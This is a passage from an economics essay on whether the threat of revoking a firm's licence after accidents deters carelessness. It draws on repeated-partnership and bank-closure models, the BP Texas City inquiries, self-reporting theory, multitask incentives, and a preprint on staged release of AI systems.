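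Similar reasoning applies when no contract is available and people can only stop cooperating with each other. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who cannot see each other's effort and observe only a common result. They punish bad results by withdrawing effort, and sometimes do so by mistake because bad results can follow honest work. In the best arrangement that treats the partners alike, the average cost of these mistakes is the gain from shirking divided by (ℓ − 1), where ℓ is how many times as likely a bad result becomes when a partner shirks. For the example firm ℓ is 3, so the cost is $100m divided by 2, or $50m a year. This equals a careful firm's expected yearly loss from a 1% chance of losing $5bn. If carelessness raises the accident rate only from 1% to 1.1%, the cost is $1bn a year.

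Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also distinguish "bad news", which arrives more often when someone shirks, from "good news", which arrives more often when everyone works. Biais and colleagues note that the losses in their model are bad news. The difference matters when people can react quickly. An accident is equally strong evidence whether the regulator reviews the firm daily or yearly. But a day without good news is almost as likely at a careful firm as at a careless one, so a regulator that punished firms for such days would make mistakes nearly all the time.

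A regulator can make fewer mistakes by waiting for more than one accident. Suppose it revokes a licence only after two accidents in ten years. A firm that takes care throughout has about a 0.5% chance of losing its licence in that time, and a firm that never does has about a 3.7% chance, nearly eight times as high. If one accident were enough, the chances would be about 10% and 26%. Waiting for the second accident protects careful firms, but it narrows the gap between their chances and those of careless firms from 16 percentage points to about 3. The licence would have to be worth roughly five times as much to deter a firm from being careless throughout the decade.

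### Investigating after the accident

Defenders of revocation can reply that the regulator does not have to treat all accidents alike. It can investigate first and revoke only if it finds fault. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a careless firm loses its licence after an accident and ρ₀ the chance that a careful firm does. The condition becomes

[(λ + Δλ) × ρ₁ − λ × ρ₀] × V ≥ c.

Suppose investigators find fault in 80% of careless firms' accidents and, by mistake, in 10% of careful firms' accidents. In the example, a careless firm then has a 2.4% chance of losing its licence each year, and a careful firm has a 0.1% chance. The gap is 2.3 percentage points, so the licence value needed to make the firm take care falls from $5bn to about $4.3bn. A careful firm's risk of losing its licence also falls by 90%.

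The threat becomes stronger when the regulator revokes less often, only after accidents with a finding of fault. Accidents without such a finding happen more often to careful firms (0.9% a year) than to careless ones (0.6%), so revoking after them as well would give firms a small reason not to take care.

| Yearly accident rate, careful and careless | Regulator revokes after | Yearly chance of revocation, careful and careless | Licence value needed (V) | Yearly profit needed after paying for care |
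|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | every accident | 1% and 3% | $5bn | $550m |
| 1% and 3% | a finding of fault | 0.1% and 2.4% | $4.3bn | $440m |
| 1% and 1.1% | every accident | 1% and 1.1% | $100bn | $11bn |
| 1% and 1.1% | a finding of fault | 0.1% and 0.88% | $12.8bn | $1.3bn |
| 0.01% and 0.11% | every accident | 0.01% and 0.11% | $100bn | $10bn |
| 0.01% and 0.11% | a finding of fault | 0.001% and 0.088% | $115bn | $11.5bn |

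Investigation helps most when careful and careless firms have accidents almost equally often. With rates of 1% and 1.1%, it reduces the licence value needed by almost seven-eighths. Investigation does not help when accidents are very rare and an accident is already strong evidence of carelessness. The investigators then mainly weaken the threat by clearing a fifth of careless firms. Even investigators who never made a mistake would reduce the value needed only from $100bn to $91bn.

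Investigators also have to be fairly good at finding fault. If 1% of careful firms and 3% of careless firms have accidents, and investigators wrongly find fault with 10% of the careful firms that do, they must catch at least 70% of the careless firms that have accidents. Otherwise the threat is weaker than under automatic revocation, although careful firms are still less likely to lose their licences. The threat also depends on investigators examining the care that prevents accidents, since a firm judged by its paperwork has a reason to improve its paperwork instead.

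### What the inquiries into Texas City could establish

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. As the tower filled, the level indicator showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited, probably when an idling diesel truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

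The stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high in most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, investigated these events. The same bad practice could continue for years without a disaster, and whether one occurred depended partly on whether anything nearby could ignite the vapour.

The Board's findings support the claim that an accident can reveal a lack of care that regulators had missed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had inspected the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, but had not recognised the danger of a catastrophe. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21m. The Board reviewed over 30,000 documents, conducted 370 interviews and found that cost-cutting, failure to invest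 and pressure to produce had impaired safety. BP had aimed for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and the central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

BP also commissioned and paid for an inquiry, at the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. The Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents, and 7,451 workers answered a survey. The Panel concluded that BP had not provided effective leadership on preventing fires, explosions and leaks, and that it had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that it was controlling these larger dangers.

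The Panel found serious deviations from safe practice at every refinery, including the four that had not had an explosion. At Whiting, in Indiana, its consultants discovered that seven of eight pressure-relief devices on one tower had shown higher than intended pressure in every quarterly log for two years. They considered this an imminent hazard. BP corrected it quickly, but only after outsiders had read the logs that recorded the careless practice.

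The Panel wrote that it "did not develop or identify sufficient information to conclude" whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money. CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported this as a finding of no evidence that BP had intentionally scrimped, which makes it sound as if the Panel had cleared the company, when it had left the question open. BP's own report of December 2005, which CBS News quoted, found no evidence that anyone had consciously or intentionally put others at risk.

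These conclusions conflict less with OSHA's 301 wilful violations than they seem to, because "wilful" legally includes plain indifference to the rules as well as intentional disregard. A regulator would have found it difficult to revoke the licence if it had to prove intent, but the Board's evidence would have provided most of what it needed if it had to show only that maintenance and training were inadequate.

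The Board's report is better evidence than the Panel's on what caused the explosion. The Baker Panel had instructions not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event". It made its assessment in 2006, after BP had begun its reforms. Nobody testified to it under oath, and BP withheld privileged documents and certain emails. A licensing regulator could have stronger powers to demand evidence, but a firm that stood to lose its licence might also cooperate less.

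Neither inquiry shows how often investigators would find fault with a careful firm, the ρ₀ of the condition above. The Panel had no survey results from other companies for comparison, and it warned that BP was probably not alone in its failings. If the same scrutiny would uncover similar failings at almost any refinery, finding them after an explosion is only weak evidence that the firm was careless rather than unlucky. Within BP, the Panel praised the open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but found that the company had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses a later fatal naphtha release and fire at Toledo. That accident is consistent with the Panel's concerns, but one accident cannot show that the Panel's judgments predict risk.

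Thorough investigation also takes time. The Board published its final report two years after the explosion. If the example firm kept its licence until such a report appeared, discounting at 10% a year would reduce the present value of losing it by 17%. The licence value needed to make the firm take care would rise from $4.3bn to about $5.3bn, which is more than immediate automatic revocation would require. A careful firm would still be much less likely to lose its licence than under the automatic rule.

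### Accidents that destroy the firm

Revocation takes away a firm's future profits, but a bad enough accident may destroy them first. An airline may lose its passengers after a crash, and a company with one plant may lose the plant. Let s be the share of V that the accident itself destroys. If the regulator revokes after every accident with probability ρ, the condition for taking care becomes

Δλ × [s + (1 − s) × ρ] × V ≥ c.

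If an accident would destroy 80% of the example firm's $5bn, taking care is already worth $80m a year to the firm without any threat to its licence. Certain revocation adds only $20m. If the accident would destroy the firm completely, s is 1 and ρ drops out of the condition, so the firm has the same reason to take care however likely the regulator is to revoke its licence.

Texas City was far from this limit. The Board put the financial losses at more than $1.5bn, and CBS News reported that BP planned to invest about $1bn in the site over five years. A company that survives such an accident still has future profits to lose.

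A firm may be careless even if an accident would destroy it, because its future profits are worth less than c/Δλ or because its managers do not expect to be there when the accident happens. The threat of revocation cannot correct this, and after the accident there is no dangerous firm left to remove. More deterrence has to come from penalties on people or companies that would survive the firm, such as its managers or parent company. Otherwise the regulator has to act before the accident.

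## The objection that the regulator will not revoke

The owners of a power station know that the regulator will decide whether to revoke their licence only after an accident, when closing the station can no longer prevent the harm. Revocation would eliminate jobs, reduce the electricity supply and lose investors much of the money they put into the plant. If the owners expect officials to leave the licence in place to avoid those losses, ρ is low, and even a valuable licence gives them little reason to take care.

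Suppose a serious accident at the example firm does $50bn of harm and, with or without care, the firm brings society $1bn a year in benefits after all costs except those of accidents. If the firm takes care, the expected harm is $500m a year, so society gains $500m a year by keeping it open. If it does not, the expected harm is $1.5bn a year, so society loses $500m a year by keeping it open.

Before any accident, a rule of certain revocation looks worthwhile. If it makes the firm take care, it prevents $1bn of expected harm a year. Its expected cost is $50m a year, because each year there is a 1% chance of closing a careful firm whose future net benefits are worth $5bn at a discount rate of 10%. After an accident, revocation would still lose the $5bn, but the threat has already succeeded or failed. A regulator that considers only the future of this firm will therefore spare it. Economists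 call a policy time-inconsistent if the authority wants to announce it beforehand but abandon it when the time comes. Firms that foresee this will ignore the announcement.

### What an accident reveals about the next one

Suppose first that all firms face the same temptation and differ in nothing else. An accident then gives the regulator no new reason to revoke, because the regulator learns nothing from it about whether the firm will take care in future. That depends on the profits and penalties ahead of the firm, which are the same after an accident as before. If the regulator expects the firm to take care from now on, it would lose $500m a year by closing it. If it expects carelessness, it would gain by closing the firm, but it had the same reason to do so the day before the accident.

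Expectations could give the regulator a reason to revoke. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave a firm that has cheated them because they expect it to cheat again. Likewise, if everyone expected a firm that kept its licence after an accident to be careless from then on, the regulator would prefer to close it, and the threat would be credible. But such a threat is fragile, because after an accident the firm and the regulator would both gain from agreeing to start afresh. The firm would keep its licence and society would keep $500m a year.

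The regulator has a better reason to revoke if some firms are persistently careless, perhaps because of the people who run them. Suppose 10% of firms are like this and have three times as many accidents as the rest. The odds that a given firm is careless start at 1 to 9 and triple with each accident, to 1 to 3 after one, 1 to 1 after two and 3 to 1 after three.

| Accidents so far | Chance that the firm is careless | Expected harm a year | Net benefit of leaving it open |
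|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $600m | $400m |
| 1 | 25% | $750m | $250m |
| 2 | 50% | $1bn | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | $1.25bn | −$250m |
| 4 | 90% | $1.4bn | −$400m |

Revoking the licence is strictly worthwhile only after the third accident, when accidents have already caused $150bn of harm. After the first accident, the firm is probably still careful, and closing it would cost society $250m a year.

The table ignores accident-free years, each of which reduces the odds that the firm is careless by about 2%. If the regulator counts those years, two accidents are never quite enough to make the firm as likely to be careless as not, and a third is enough only if it happens in the firm's first 55 years. A careless firm has about a 23% chance of having three accidents in that time.

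### Waiting before an irreversible step

Closing a power station is hard to undo, because its operators find other jobs and idle equipment deteriorates. The regulator's ability to close it later is a real option, meaning a right to take a costly, hard-to-reverse step at a time of one's choosing. Revoking the licence today uses up that right, so if the regulator may soon know more about the firm, it can do better by waiting, even when closing the station already looks slightly better than leaving it open.

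The value of waiting depends on what the regulator expects to learn. If it can learn only from further accidents, waiting is worth little because accidents are so rare. At a discount rate of 10%, the regulator in the example should revoke the licence once the chance that the firm is careless exceeds about 54%, instead of 50%.

An inquiry makes waiting more attractive. Suppose that, after the third accident, investigators need two years to establish for certain whether the firm is careless. Letting the firm operate until then costs about $450m in expected net harm. But there is a 25% chance that the investigators will clear the firm and save society $5bn, and that chance is worth about $1bn today. The regulator should therefore wait unless the chance of carelessness exceeds about 85%, and it would need a fourth accident to be that sure. Immediate revocation after a first accident becomes even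 less likely, and the firm can foresee this too.

Yet an inquiry can also make the threat more credible. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that investigators find fault in 80% of careless firms' accidents and 10% of careful firms'. A finding of fault then multiplies the odds of carelessness by eight, almost as much as two more accidents would. After a first accident, it raises the chance that the firm is careless from 25% to 73%, enough to make revocation worthwhile. But the finding justifies revocation only if past carelessness predicts future carelessness, and a firm that has dismissed the managers responsible can argue that the finding concerns people who no longer work there.

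The regulator can also suspend the licence during the inquiry, as the FAA did when it grounded the DC-10 airliner in 1979 and let it fly again after investigators blamed maintenance. Suspension prevents accidents in the meantime and lets the regulator decide later whether to close the firm or let it resume. But it is a much milder penalty than revocation. Two years without profits would cost the example firm about $1bn, a fifth of the loss needed to make it take care.

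### Models in which everyone is learning

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study withdrawal as the end of a process of learning. An activity, such as selling a new drug, is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests before launch, and evidence continues to arrive afterwards. The best policy for society sets three thresholds for the probability that the activity is good. Before launch, the firm should abandon testing if the probability falls far enough and launch if it rises far enough. After launch, it should stop for good if the probability falls to a third threshold, which is below the break-even point because continuing also produces information.

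The firm in this model earns the same profit whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. The regulator can charge it damages for as long as it sells a bad product, or commit to ordering withdrawal at a chosen threshold. It can also require approval before launch. Henry and colleagues find that the firm gives up testing sooner under damages than under a withdrawal order that would end sales at the same point, because damages also reduce what it can earn from a bad product before it withdraws.

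The best combination depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If the benefit is small, the regulator should use damages to discourage firms from testing too many doubtful products. If it is large, as with a vaccine, the regulator should drop damages altogether. It should also approve sooner and withdraw later than would be best if the firm were certain to test the product anyway.

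In the main model, evidence arrives as a continuous stream. Henry and colleagues also consider accidents that can happen only if the activity is bad. One such accident proves that the activity is bad, so the regulator orders withdrawal immediately. The threat is credible because no doubt remains. An explosion at a refinery does not provide that kind of proof.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine whether a regulator should be able to reopen an approval at all. It approves or blocks an activity before anyone knows its yearly effect on society, θ. If it approves, it learns θ after one period and can order the firm to undo the activity at a cost k. Let n be the weight of the remaining years. The regulator gives the order only if the future harm exceeds the cost:

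−nθ > k.

If θ is between −k/n and 0, the activity continues, although the regulator would have blocked it had it known θ. At a discount rate of 10%, n is 10 for a plant that would run indefinitely. If closing the example firm cost $3bn, the regulator would revoke the licence only if it were more than 80% sure that the firm was careless, even if it could learn nothing more by waiting. It would be that sure only after a fourth accident.

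In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, information arrives only if the activity goes ahead, whereas the classic literature on real options assumes that it arrives whatever the decision-maker does. The chance to learn can justify approving an activity that looks slightly harmful on average. The regulator should block the activity at the start only if its expected effect is negative and k is large enough. A regulator that suspends a power station can still learn from an inquiry, but it learns nothing more from the station's accident record.

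Firms may refuse to invest if the regulator can reverse its approval. In an illustrative example, a new plant would earn its owner $100m a year. It has a one-in-five chance of harming society by $1bn a year, and otherwise would benefit society by $500m a year. Closing it after the first year would cost the owner $5bn. The regulator would close a harmful plant, because doing so would avoid $10bn of future harm. The owner therefore expects to lose $100m and does not build. If the regulator promised never to reopen the approval, the owner would build and society would gain $2.2bn on average. A subsidy of slightly more than $100m would also persuade the owner to build, and society would gain $3.2bn on average because the regulator could still close the plant if it proved harmful.

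Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that, where such subsidies are impossible, promising to be lenient can also be better than giving up review. But that promise is harder to keep, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but can hardly tell what standard it applied.

In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI systems whose harm to society is uncertain. The regulator either permits full release or limits the developer to a trial with some of the population. It then uses what everyone has learned to decide whether to approve wider release or order withdrawal. The best trial size depends on how the expected future gain from the information compares with the net harm of letting one more person use the system now. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the AI developer Anthropic's restricted release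 of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial.

Taxes on harm work less well than the two-stage policy in this model, because developers are more optimistic than the regulator and expect to pay too little. The regulator could correct a tax for this optimism if it knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. Limited liability further weakens taxes on realised harm. The two-stage policy achieves the best outcome despite both problems. If release is irreversible, a trial is pointless, and the regulator should allow only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

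The regulator in this model chooses its policy afresh in each period, without committing in advance. It withdraws a system only when withdrawal is the best choice at that point, so its threat to withdraw is credible. A small trial should also be easier to end than a full release, because fewer people depend on the system.

### What changes when care is hidden

In these models of learning about risk, the danger is a property of the product that the firm cannot secretly change. Guerreiro and colleagues write that their central problem is how the regulator and the developer can learn about this danger together, which they distinguish from extracting hidden information from the developer. The best time to withdraw a product then depends on what the evidence shows about its future. But a regulator that wants to deter carelessness must sometimes revoke a licence when the evidence about the future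 does not justify it.

The example shows how far apart these aims can be. Suppose the regulator revokes only after the third accident, and a firm could take care but is tempted not to. If the firm is careful, losing a dollar at its next accident is equivalent, on average, to losing one-eleventh of a dollar today (with a 1% accident rate and a 10% discount rate, 1 / (1 + 10)). The second accident therefore costs the firm one-eleventh as much as the third, and the first costs one-eleventh as much as the second. If the firm earns $550m a year, it loses $5bn at the third accident but only about $41m at the first. Reducing the chance of that first loss by two percentage points is worth less than $1m a year to the firm, while care costs $100m.

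Such a firm would not take care until it had had two accidents. It would take care from the start only if it earned at least about $67bn a year.

If ordinary firms skip care until their last chance, they have as many early accidents as persistently careless firms, so the regulator can no longer use those accidents to tell the two apart. After two accidents the chance that a firm is persistently careless is still 10%, and a third raises it only to 25%. The regulator would therefore no longer want to revoke the licence after the third accident, and the firms would know this.

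When care is hidden, the regulator also needs to make the opposite promise. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's main model, the regulator may have to promise to be more lenient than it will later want to be, so that firms invest. To deter carelessness, it has to promise to be harsher. They do find a case for harshness when only the firm learns θ and it can convince the regulator that all is well by doing something visible, such as lowering its prices after a merger. The regulator may then get lower prices by committing itself to a stricter test than it would later want. But this case involves prices, which the regulator can see, unlike care.

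### When many firms fail together

Economists have studied the same problem in banking, where closure means taking away a bank's licence. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, examine what a regulator will do when it cannot commit in advance, rather than what it should announce. Kasa and Spiegel, in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, cite their work when discussing an American law that calls for "prompt corrective action" against weak banks. The law also requires regulators to deal with troubled banks in the least costly way and leaves them much discretion over how. Kasa and Spiegel mention two other explanations for leniency in the literature. Regulators may be waiting because closure is irreversible, or their interests may differ from those of taxpayers.

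Leniency can also depend on how many banks are in trouble. Closing a few failed banks does little damage, because the survivors can buy them. If many fail at once, there are too few healthy buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, show that this gives banks a reason to herd, for instance by making similar investments, so that they fail together if they fail at all, which raises the risk of a general crisis. Small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large ones, which may expect a rescue even if they fail alone.

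Power companies could also protect their licences by all neglecting the same thing. If one of twenty neglects its valves, the regulator can close it and the other nineteen can supply more electricity. If all twenty neglect their valves equally and one has an accident, an inquiry will find the same fault at every company, and the regulator could not close them all without cutting off the electricity supply. It may still revoke the licence of the company that had the accident, but that company's lawyers will ask why the others keep theirs. The companies can reach this position without conspiring, as long as each sees that its licence is safer if it follows the common practice.

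### Ways to make the threat credible

A legislature can take the choice away from the regulator by making revocation mandatory after certain accidents. This works only if the law defines those accidents by something that officials cannot easily reinterpret, such as the number of deaths. If the law required revocation after "serious negligence", a reluctant regulator could decide that the negligence was not serious. But a rule based on deaths alone gives up the advantages of an inquiry. The legislature also faces the same temptation as the regulator when a large employer is about to close, and it can pass an exemption. But doing so takes time and public votes, so a mandatory rule raises ρ without making it 1.

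Giving the decision to an independent body may help if its members do not have to answer for lost jobs. Suppose it is instructed to count only part of the firm's $1bn in yearly benefits. To revoke after the first accident but not before, it must count more than $600m, the expected harm from a firm with no accidents, and less than $750m, the expected harm after one. If it counted only half the benefits, it would close every firm immediately. If all firms are equally careless, no amount would make it revoke only after an accident, because the expected harm is the same before and after. A tribunal that asks only whether the firm broke a rule avoids this difficulty, provided it has a rule to apply and evidence of the breach.

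Caldwell (2005), in *An Analysis of Closure Policy under Alternative Regulatory Structures*, compares two arrangements. In one, a single authority supervises, closes and winds up banks. In the other, a supervisor closes them and a deposit insurer winds them up at the lowest cost. Banks choose how much risk to take in response to the announced policy, so the division of tasks can affect their conduct. But Caldwell assumes that the decision to close is credible, so the comparison is not evidence that an independent body would actually close a bank.

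A regulator that oversees many firms has a reason to carry out the threat. Sparing a careful firm saves society $5bn, but if one other firm concludes that it too would be spared and stops taking care, the extra harm is $1bn a year, worth $10bn. With 99 other firms, even a 1% chance that they would all stop taking care outweighs the $5bn saving. This is the strongest reply to the claim that revocation is never worthwhile once the harm is done, because it does not depend on any difference between careful and careless firms.

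But the regulator must have a chance to build that reputation. A regulator that oversees 100 careful firms handles about one serious accident a year, while one that oversees three handles one every 33 years, and the officials who would benefit from a tough decision will have retired long before the next accident. Other firms must also be able to tell why the regulator spared a firm. If it says that the inquiry found no fault, they cannot easily know whether it was being fair or lenient. A reputation for closing plants may also leave no investors willing to build one.

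Protecting the regulator's reputation is more likely to justify revocation when revocation costs less. If a rival can take over the plant, society keeps the $1bn a year. A new operator has a 10% chance of being careless, while the existing operator has a 25% chance after its first accident. Replacing it then reduces expected harm by $150m a year, worth $1.5bn, so revocation is worthwhile if the handover costs less than that. If all operators are equally tempted to skimp, replacing one brings no direct benefit, but the regulator's reputation has to be worth only more than the cost of the handover, rather than the $5bn cost of closure.

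Acharya and Yorulmazer argued in a 2004 version of their paper that letting healthy banks buy failed ones at a discount might reduce herding, and that partly nationalising rescued banks might too. A bank that expects to buy its rivals cheaply has a reason to be healthy when they fail. The discount also keeps the threat strong, because the failed bank's owners cannot recover its full value. But each takeover leaves fewer firms, which may make the next revocation harder.

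When no rival is ready to take over, the government can appoint temporary managers to keep the service running while the old owners lose their claim on its profits. The owners of a power station would then lose V without the station having to close. But the managers have no licence to lose and may know less about the plant than the people they replace. They also inherit any danger caused by years of neglected maintenance, and they depend on the existing staff, whose habits may have been part of the problem.

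A firm that foresees any of these arrangements can make itself harder to replace. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook made a break-up costlier by integrating its platform with WhatsApp, the messaging company it had bought. They prove that if a firm can choose how much undoing its activity will cost, and the regulator cannot commit itself, the firm will choose a higher cost than is best for society. A power company might likewise build control systems that only its own engineers understand. Temporary managers would then need the owners' cooperation to keep supplying electricity.

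## The objection that the threat worsens conduct

The threat of revocation may make some firms more dangerous than they would be without it. A power company can protect its licence without making anyone safer, by making itself hard to replace, hiding accidents, improving its records instead of its maintenance, or avoiding finding out what is wrong with its plant. And a company that expects to lose its licence whatever it does has little reason to try to keep it.

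### Hiding accidents

A company can't hide an explosion that kills 15 people, but it may be able to hide a leak that stays inside the fence, or what its managers knew before an explosion. Suppose the example firm has an accident that the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering on its own. If the regulator revokes the licence after every accident it learns of, reporting this one costs the firm $5bn for certain, while hiding it costs $2.5bn on average, so the firm hides it. The firm also has too little reason to prevent the next accident. If accidents cost it only $2.5bn on average, care is worth $50m a year to it, half of what care costs.

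Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when people will own up. In their model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a penalty R. If he keeps quiet, the authority catches him with probability d and makes him pay a larger penalty H. He reports the harm if

R ≤ d × H.

The condition is the same whether he caused the harm on purpose or by accident. If the authority sets R equal to d × H, a person who causes harm pays as much on average as he would without self-reporting, so deterrence is no weaker. The authority also saves the expense of investigating people who confess. H should be as large as possible, for the reason Becker gave.

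A firm can lose its licence only once, so H cannot exceed V unless the law adds some other punishment. If reporting an accident also costs V, the firm will report only if it is sure to be caught. Yet R must be at least c/Δλ, or $5bn, to make the firm take care. The two requirements together give

V ≥ c / (Δλ × d).

If the regulator has an even chance of discovering a hidden accident, the licence must be worth $10bn, and a reported accident must cost the firm half of that. If the licence is worth $20bn, the regulator could close anywhere from a quarter to half of the firm's capacity after a reported accident, and all of it after discovering a hidden one.

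Defenders of revocation can therefore reserve the full penalty for concealment. A falsified log or a deleted message may prove concealment even where careless maintenance left no evidence. The regulator also has a reason to revoke the licence of a firm that conceals, because it can no longer trust what the firm tells it. Incomplete disclosure can count as concealment, as it did for the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Kaplow and Shavell cite an American law under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to a fine or prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself. The threat of prison raises H above the value of the licence, and it does society little harm if people report rather than risk being imprisoned.

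The leniency has to be generous, and firms have to believe in it. Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts for reporting are often too small, given the chance of escaping detection. They also note that some people do not know they have done anything reportable, while others know that they are unlikely to be caught. If reporting an accident would cost a firm $5bn of the value of a $20bn licence, the firm will hide any accident that it thinks has less than a 25% chance of being discovered. The firm must also trust the regulator not to revoke the licence after reading the report, which may contain all the evidence needed to revoke it.

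Concealment also weakens the case for penalising small accidents. In the earlier example, one burst tank in ten causes a disaster, and acting on every burst cuts the licence value needed from $100bn to $10bn. If firms hide the harmless bursts and the regulator discovers only one in ten of them, the value needed rises to about $53bn. Hiding a toxic spill can also increase the harm it does, since an early report may help to contain it.

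### Too little left to protect

After an accident, the example firm may have to wait years for a decision on its licence, and it may still be running the plant. If it has a 90% chance of losing the case, another accident would cost it only its 10% chance of keeping $5bn, or $0.5bn. Care is then worth $10m a year to the firm, a tenth of what it costs. Let q be the chance of losing the pending case. The firm takes care in the meantime only if

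(1 − q) × V ≥ c/Δλ.

A firm whose licence is worth exactly $5bn fails this test as soon as it has any chance of losing. A firm with a $20bn licence keeps taking care until that chance exceeds 75%. Faster proceedings shorten the period of neglect but do not change the test.

Some firms, like the insured banks in Hellmann and colleagues' model, can gamble as well as neglect to take care. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, finds that the prospect of losing its charter, or licence to operate, can make a bank either extremely cautious or extremely risk-taking, and that risk-taking becomes more likely as the charter loses value.

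Ritchken, Thomson and colleagues (1991), in *On Flexibility, Capital Structure, and Investment Decisions for the Insured Bank*, build a model that includes Marcus's as a special case. In their terms, limited liability gives the owners a put option, the right to hand over the bank's assets in exchange for its debts. This option is worth more when the assets are riskier. The owners also hold a call option on the charter, because they receive its value if the bank survives, and this option is worth more when the bank is safe.

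An example adapted from theirs shows why the choice can be all or nothing. A bank has assets of $100 and deposits of $99, interest rates are zero, and a risky investment gains or loses 20% with equal probability. If the bank takes no risk, its owners have $1 and the charter. If it puts everything into the risky investment, they have $21 and the charter half the time, and nothing otherwise. With a charter worth $5.94, taking no risk is worth $6.94 to the owners, and the gamble is worth $13.47 on average. Taking no risk is better for them only if the charter is worth more than $19.

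Putting half the money into the risky investment is never best for the owners. A bad result would still make the bank insolvent, so they would risk the charter just as much as if they had invested everything, and a good result would earn them less. So when the charter's value falls below $19, the bank switches directly from taking no risk to taking the largest gamble available.

Intermediate choices can make sense if the bank can change its investments before the regulator next examines it. In a two-period example from Ritchken and colleagues, a bank with the $5.94 charter does best by first putting seven-eighths of its money into the risky investment. If that succeeds, the bank invests safely. If it fails, the bank has $82.50 left to cover deposits of $99, and puts everything into the risky investment, because a 20% gain in the second period would bring it back to exactly $99 in time for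 the audit. In their simulations, more opportunities to change investments make the bank willing to risk its charter even when the owners have more of their own money in the bank.

Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking*, finds a similar jump when he derives the charter's value from the bank's own expected profits. A small loss of market power or a slightly higher interest rate can turn a safe bank into a risky one. He suggests this might explain why solvency problems appeared so suddenly among American banks in the 1980s.

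A power company has fewer ways to gamble than a bank, but it can still postpone shutdowns and run its equipment too hard if it expects to lose its licence. The best reply is that the regulator does not have to leave the firm in charge while the case is pending. In the earlier example, where a serious accident does $50bn of harm, a careless operator costs society $500m a year more than it contributes. If the pending case has made the firm careless, suspending its licence saves that $500m a year, even if the firm was careful before. Temporary managers could keep the electricity flowing during the suspension, or the regulator could downsize the firm instead of suspending its licence.

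Paying the firm for a safe final period reduces the penalty of losing its licence. Suppose a firm that loses its case receives a payment, provided it has had no further accident. If the firm has a 90% chance of losing and its licence is worth $5bn, the payment would have to be $5bn to make it take care, and losing the licence would then cost it nothing. If the licence is worth $20bn, about $3.3bn would be enough, so most of the penalty would remain.

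A final warning avoids the problem. If the regulator decides to leave the licence in place but revoke it after the next accident, the firm again has all of V to lose.

### Good records and neglected valves

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, offer an explanation for why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond to bonuses. A worker usually has several tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks draws time away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does better with a small bonus or none.

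Investigators can read a maintenance log more easily than they can find out how carefully someone tested a valve two years ago. In the earlier example, they find fault in 80% of careless firms' accidents. Suppose a careless firm spends $20m a year on immaculate records, which reduce its figure to 30% but prevent no accidents.

| What the firm pays for | Yearly spending | Yearly chance of revocation | Spending plus expected loss, $5bn licence | Spending plus expected loss, $20bn licence |
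|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2.4% | $120m | $480m |
| Records | $20m | 0.9% | $65m | $200m |
| Care | $100m | 0.1% | $105m | $120m |

A firm with a $5bn licence would take care if it could not buy better records. Because it can, it buys them instead and still has three accidents a century. Any firm with a licence worth between about $1.3bn and $10bn would do the same. Being able to buy good records raises the licence value needed for care from $4.3bn to $10bn.

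So far the firm has wasted $20m but is no more dangerous than it would be without the threat. The threat makes it more dangerous only if record-keeping takes time or money from maintenance that the firm would otherwise have done. This is quite possible at a plant with a fixed number of technicians. But keeping better records does not always reduce care. A checklist that requires a technician to open the valve before he signs the form improves both.

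Automatic revocation after every accident avoids this problem, because paperwork does not prevent accidents. It can make a firm take care when the licence is worth only $5bn, half the value needed when good records can mislead investigators, though it is much harder on careful firms. The alternative is to make investigators harder to mislead, for instance by having them test equipment that survived the accident and question the night shift. For this to work on a firm with a $5bn licence, they would have to find fault in at least 57% of the accidents at careless firms with good records.

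### Reasons not to look

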